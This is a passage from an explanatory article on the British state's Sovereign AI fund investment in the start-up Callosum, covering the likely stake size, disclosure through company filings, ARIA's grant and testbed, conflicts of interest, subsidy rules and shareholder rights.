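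The fund might also have paid in the spring for shares that Callosum would issue later, a common arrangement called an advance subscription. Investors who do this often get a discount on the next round's price. If Sovereign AI got one, each pound it invested bought more of Callosum than a pound from Atomico did. It probably paid the same price as the other investors if it joined the August round instead.

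### How large could the stake be?

Sovereign AI told EMEA Finance that it didn't comment on individual amounts. Its *Backing British AI Startups* gives a minimum investment of £1 million and a maximum of £10 million or £20 million, which allows a rough estimate of the stake.

The table uses UKTN's conversion of $100 million to £73.5 million. The two company valuations are hypothetical and include the new money.

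| State's payment | In dollars | Share of the August round | Share of Callosum if worth $400 million | Share of Callosum if worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | $1.4 million | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| £10 million | $13.6 million | 13.6% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| £20 million | $27.2 million | 27.2% | 6.8% | 2.7% |

Bloomberg called the state's investment "significant", which would be an odd word for 1.4% of a round. The payment is more likely to be near £10 million or £20 million than £1 million, but the word is too vague to distinguish between the two larger figures. The fund could also have made an exception to its usual limits.

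The state's stake, whatever its size in August, will shrink if Callosum sells more shares and the state doesn't buy any. If the state owned 3.4% and new investors later bought 20% of the enlarged company, the state's stake would fall to about 2.7%, although it could still be worth more if the share price had risen.

### What could company filings settle?

The Next Web expected filings at Companies House, the official register, to settle the ownership question within a quarter. The filings should show the valuation before they show the state's share.

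A company that issues shares has to file a form called a *Return of allotment of shares*. It includes the price of the new shares, the total number of shares in the company, and the rights of each class, such as who gets paid first if the company closes. Anyone can then estimate the valuation:

valuation after the round ≈ price per new share × total number of shares

For example, if Callosum had sold shares at $20 each and had 30 million shares after the round, its valuation would have been $600 million. The estimate leaves out options promised to staff, which investors usually count.

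The buyers' names aren't on the form. A company lists its shareholders in its confirmation statement, which it has to file at least once a year. Callosum Technologies was founded on 13 August 2025, so its first statement only had to cover the year to 12 August 2026, eight days before the company announced the round. If the August investors received their shares after that date, Callosum may not have to name them until August 2027.

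A search for "Sovereign AI" on that list may also miss the state's stake. According to Narayan's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), the fund buys shares through British Technology Investments (BTI), a company the government already owned. BTI also invests for the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, so a reader who found BTI on a shareholder list couldn't tell from its name alone which fund had paid.

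### What does ARIA's grant pay for?

Bertagnoli, the Callosum engineer, said in his conference talk that ARIA had given the company "a 3 million grant" to operate Britain's first cluster with different kinds of chip in one place. He didn't name the currency, but ARIA budgets in pounds, so he probably meant £3 million, or about $4.1 million. That would be a large sum for a company whose first funding round raised $10.25 million, and more than the state paid for its shares if Sovereign AI invested only the £1 million minimum.

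The grant doesn't make ARIA a shareholder. It pays for research on integrating new chip technologies into Callosum's platform, according to Kahn.

The third, closely related kind of support is a testbed that ARIA describes in *The Scaling Inference Lab*. It has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and is run by CommonAI, a community interest company. The testbed is meant to help start-ups that have invented one component, such as a processor or a type of memory, but can't afford to build a whole AI system around it. Large suppliers mostly sell closed systems, so a start-up has few places to show that its component works.

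Each test uses a rack (a cabinet of connected computers) containing one unproven technology. Real users run AI models on it, and the laboratory compares the whole system with commercial products. Changing one thing at a time makes the result much easier to interpret, because if a rack with both a new chip and a new network ran slowly, the engineers wouldn't immediately know which was the cause.

Callosum is the technology partner for the second of four clusters, "heterogeneous orchestration". The others test ways of dividing a model among machines, switching network connections with light, and computing with light. Callosum is also integrating hardware from two of the other partners, Oriole Networks and Lumai. That could become a useful product, but a rack that combined Callosum's software with Lumai's optical processor would be a weaker test of either, because both are new.

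This cluster could supply the evidence that Callosum's own tests lack. The engineers could run the same models and tasks on the same chips, with and without Callosum's software, then publish the cost and success rate of each setup. Callosum would still be helping to test its own product, so CommonAI or an outside group should choose the tasks and the baseline.

ARIA pays for integration and testing, and partners have to match its support with money or technical work. Callosum's 3 million may be its share of the laboratory's budget or a separate grant, so adding it to the £70 million could count the same money twice.

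### Who decides, and who checks?

Ministers set Sovereign AI's mission, budget and appetite for risk. An investment committee, chaired by the fund's managing partner, makes most decisions up to a set limit, and BTI's board can decide exceptional cases. The committee reports monthly to that board and a separate strategy board, according to another of Narayan's answers published by Parallel Parliament.

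That arrangement keeps ministers out of individual deals, which should make it harder for them to reward political allies. It also means the people who know Callosum's price don't answer questions in Parliament. Narayan gave these answers in May, before the government abolished DSIT, the department that owned BTI. The Cabinet Office now makes the fund's announcements, but the business department has handled at least one information request about it, so it's unclear which minister an MP should ask.

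The Next Web reported that the undisclosed amount had drawn parliamentary attention. None of the published questions appears to ask what the state paid for its stake in Callosum, though they cover related matters. In March an MP asked about the merits of taking equity in AI companies, and Narayan replied that it would help anchor them in Britain. In May MPs asked about value for money, how the fund makes decisions, and the appointment of its managing partner. Narayan said the government would judge the fund by whether it helps important companies grow and stay in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry, as Parallel Parliament records. He gave no targets for these. An MP could ask for the amount directly, which would at least make a minister explain any refusal to disclose it.

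Conflicts of interest are a more immediate problem. *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026) reported on 4 December that Suzanne Ashman, who became managing partner in May, could profit from three start-ups that the fund has backed. She has an interest in two of them, OLIX and CuspAI, through profit-sharing arrangements with her former employers, the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, and a direct personal investment in the third. LocalGlobe and Latitude aren't among Callosum's named investors, and the fund announced its investment in Callosum before her appointment.

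Narayan had told Parliament that the managing partner takes no part in decisions where she has a real or perceived conflict. But outsiders can't check whether the fund follows that rule unless they know what her interests are. Williamson learned of them only because the business department mistakenly attached Ashman's disclosure to an email refusing the freedom of information request on grounds of cost.

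A House of Commons committee asked how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information after its chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic. This matters for Callosum because ARIA funds its research, and the company's software is meant to reduce what customers spend on models like Anthropic's. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use that law to get the grant agreement from ARIA.

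The National Audit Office (NAO) has more power than outsiders do. It audits government departments and ARIA, and can investigate whether public spending was good value. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then question the officials responsible. An audit may not reveal Callosum's price, because accounts often combine many small holdings into one total. The NAO is also more likely to study the whole fund than a single investment.

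### Should the government publish the amount?

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosing the price of one deal affects negotiations over the next. If founders know what Sovereign AI paid for a stake in a similar company, they can demand at least as much. Callosum might also find it harder to negotiate its next round if its last valuation were public. Some founders might refuse state money to avoid disclosure.

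Most of this argument is about the valuation, though, and the government could publish its payment without revealing Callosum's value. If it said it had put £10 million into the $100 million round, for example, nobody could work out the valuation, because the same payment could have bought 3.4% of a $400 million company or 1.4% of a $1 billion one.

The case for keeping even the valuation secret is weak. Anyone should be able to estimate it soon after the round from the form reporting the new shares. The government has also given figures for Agon, Fractile and OLIX, so it doesn't always treat valuations as secret.

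Taxpayers need to know how much the state invested to judge whether the investment eventually makes money and how much the state is relying on one company. An investment of £20 million would be 4% of the fund's original £500 million, while £1 million would be one small investment among many. The government could reasonably wait until a deal closes before publishing the figure, but Callosum's round was announced more than three months ago, so delay no longer protects that negotiation.

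Someone could also request the figure under freedom of information law. The department could hardly say that finding a single payment would cost too much. To refuse, it would probably have to argue that disclosure would harm commercial interests and show that the harm outweighed the public interest in knowing.

### Is the investment a subsidy?

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public investment isn't a subsidy if the company could reasonably have expected similar terms from the market. If the state pays £10 million for shares that a private investor would have bought for £8 million, it gives the company a £2 million advantage. If it pays £8 million, it gives no advantage, even if the company later fails.

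Sovereign AI claims to follow this approach. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister in the House of Lords, said that it "operates on a commercial basis". The August round is good evidence for that claim if the state bought the same shares as Atomico, at the same time and price. Atomico was investing a lot of its clients' money and had a strong reason to negotiate a low price.

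The comparison is less convincing if the fund fixed its terms in April, when no private investor had publicly committed to the new round. Even then, the state might have got a better deal than Atomico by committing early. The signing date and the type of share would show which happened.

Some of Atomico's money was public too. British Patient Capital, a state-owned investor, committed $60 million to Atomico's latest funds, according to the British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital announces total $60m commitment to Atomico’s latest funds*. If one of those funds bought the Callosum shares, taxpayers have a second, indirect stake in the company. Atomico's managers still chose the investment and put other clients' money at risk too, so the public money doesn't make the price Atomico paid unreliable.

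ARIA's grant needs a different justification because the agency gets no shares in return. Public bodies can give subsidies, but they must show that the benefits justify them and normally must list any above £100,000 in a public database. If ARIA's grant counts as a subsidy, as money paid to a company probably does, an entry in that database would settle its amount and currency.

The British Business Bank has told a UK Parliament committee that some of its programmes contain a subsidy while others are purely commercial. Callosum has received both kinds of support. The government should judge the shares by their return and ARIA's grant by the research it funds, because a profit on the shares wouldn't show that the grant was well spent.

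### How have earlier state shareholdings done?

OneWeb, a London satellite company, shows what can happen to a much larger stake. In 2020 the British government and the Indian company Bharti each agreed to invest $500 million to rescue it from bankruptcy. The rescue worked in the sense that OneWeb completed its network. In 2023 OneWeb merged with the French operator Eutelsat, which left Britain with about 11% of the Paris-based group. By the start of 2025, Eutelsat's shares had lost more than half their value since the merger. Later that year the government agreed to invest another €163 million to keep its percentage from shrinking.

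The government kept a "special share" in OneWeb, which gives it extra rights over national security. Those rights don't depend on the size of its ordinary shareholding, so they survived the merger. A special share is a much stronger tool for lasting influence over a company than a few per cent of ordinary shares.

British Patient Capital is closer to Sovereign AI's approach of making many smaller investments. By March 2023 it had invested more than £1.9 billion through 70 funds and 19 direct company holdings, according to its *BPC Annual Report 2022 23* (2023). The report also warned that the rise in valuations during the pandemic had been unsustainable. AI start-ups' valuations could prove unsustainable too. A higher valuation at Callosum's next round would give the state a paper profit, but no cash until it sold its shares.

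### What can a small shareholder do?

A small shareholder has little power under company law. A shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block a change to a company's constitution, and 5% to demand a shareholders' meeting. In the earlier table, only a £20 million investment at a $400 million valuation would reach 5%.

Investors can negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial information, a seat at board meetings or a veto over certain decisions. The lead investor usually settles these terms for everyone in the round, and Atomico led this one.

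Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* contrasts Sovereign AI with the EU's planned €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which intends to lead rounds and invest at least €100 million at a time. Leading a round with that much money would let the EU fund set its own conditions, whereas Sovereign AI would have had to persuade Atomico and Callosum to accept any special conditions. Neither Sovereign AI nor Callosum appears to have published what it agreed.

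A small shareholder normally can't stop a company like Callosum from moving abroad. Creating a new American parent company requires shareholders to exchange their shares, but the company's constitution may let a majority force the rest to do so. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June how the government would keep companies in Britain as they grow, the minister mentioned public computing, government purchasing and AI growth zones, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). She didn't mention any conditions attached to the fund's shares.

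If somebody buys Callosum, the state might have to sell its stake in return for its share of the price. Start-ups' constitutions often include a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to sell once a large enough majority accepts an offer. Ministers could still use their separate national security powers to block the sale.

If Callosum fails, lenders and other creditors get their money first, and shareholders often get nothing. The type of share matters most when a company sells for less than its investors put in. Suppose the state paid $13.6 million for 3.4% of Callosum, and a buyer later paid $60 million for the whole company. If all the shares were ordinary, the state would get about $2 million. But venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything. If all the investors, including the state, had put in $110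 million and held preferred shares with equal rights, the state would get about $7.4 million.

### Owner, funder and possible customer

The state could soon have a fourth connection to Callosum, as a customer. In the June debate, Lord Clement-Jones said that Sovereign AI's chair had promised start-ups a guaranteed route to government contracts. The minister was more cautious, saying that officials were still working out how the government could become an early customer and that public purchasing must deliver value for money.

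Owning a few per cent of Callosum gives the state almost no financial reason to favour it. If the government owned 3.4% and overpaid Callosum by £10 million on a contract, the government's stake would gain at most about £340,000. The political reason is stronger. Callosum was the fund's first investment and ministers have praised it repeatedly, so a public failure would embarrass them. A contract or another grant could keep the company going and make the original decision look better.

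The laboratory creates a similar problem, because a good result there would help Callosum win customers and raise the value of the state's shares, while a bad one would make two public bodies look unwise. ARIA makes its own funding decisions, which helps, but it has also backed Callosum. The simplest protection is for the laboratory to decide before each test what it will measure, and to publish the results even if Callosum's software loses.
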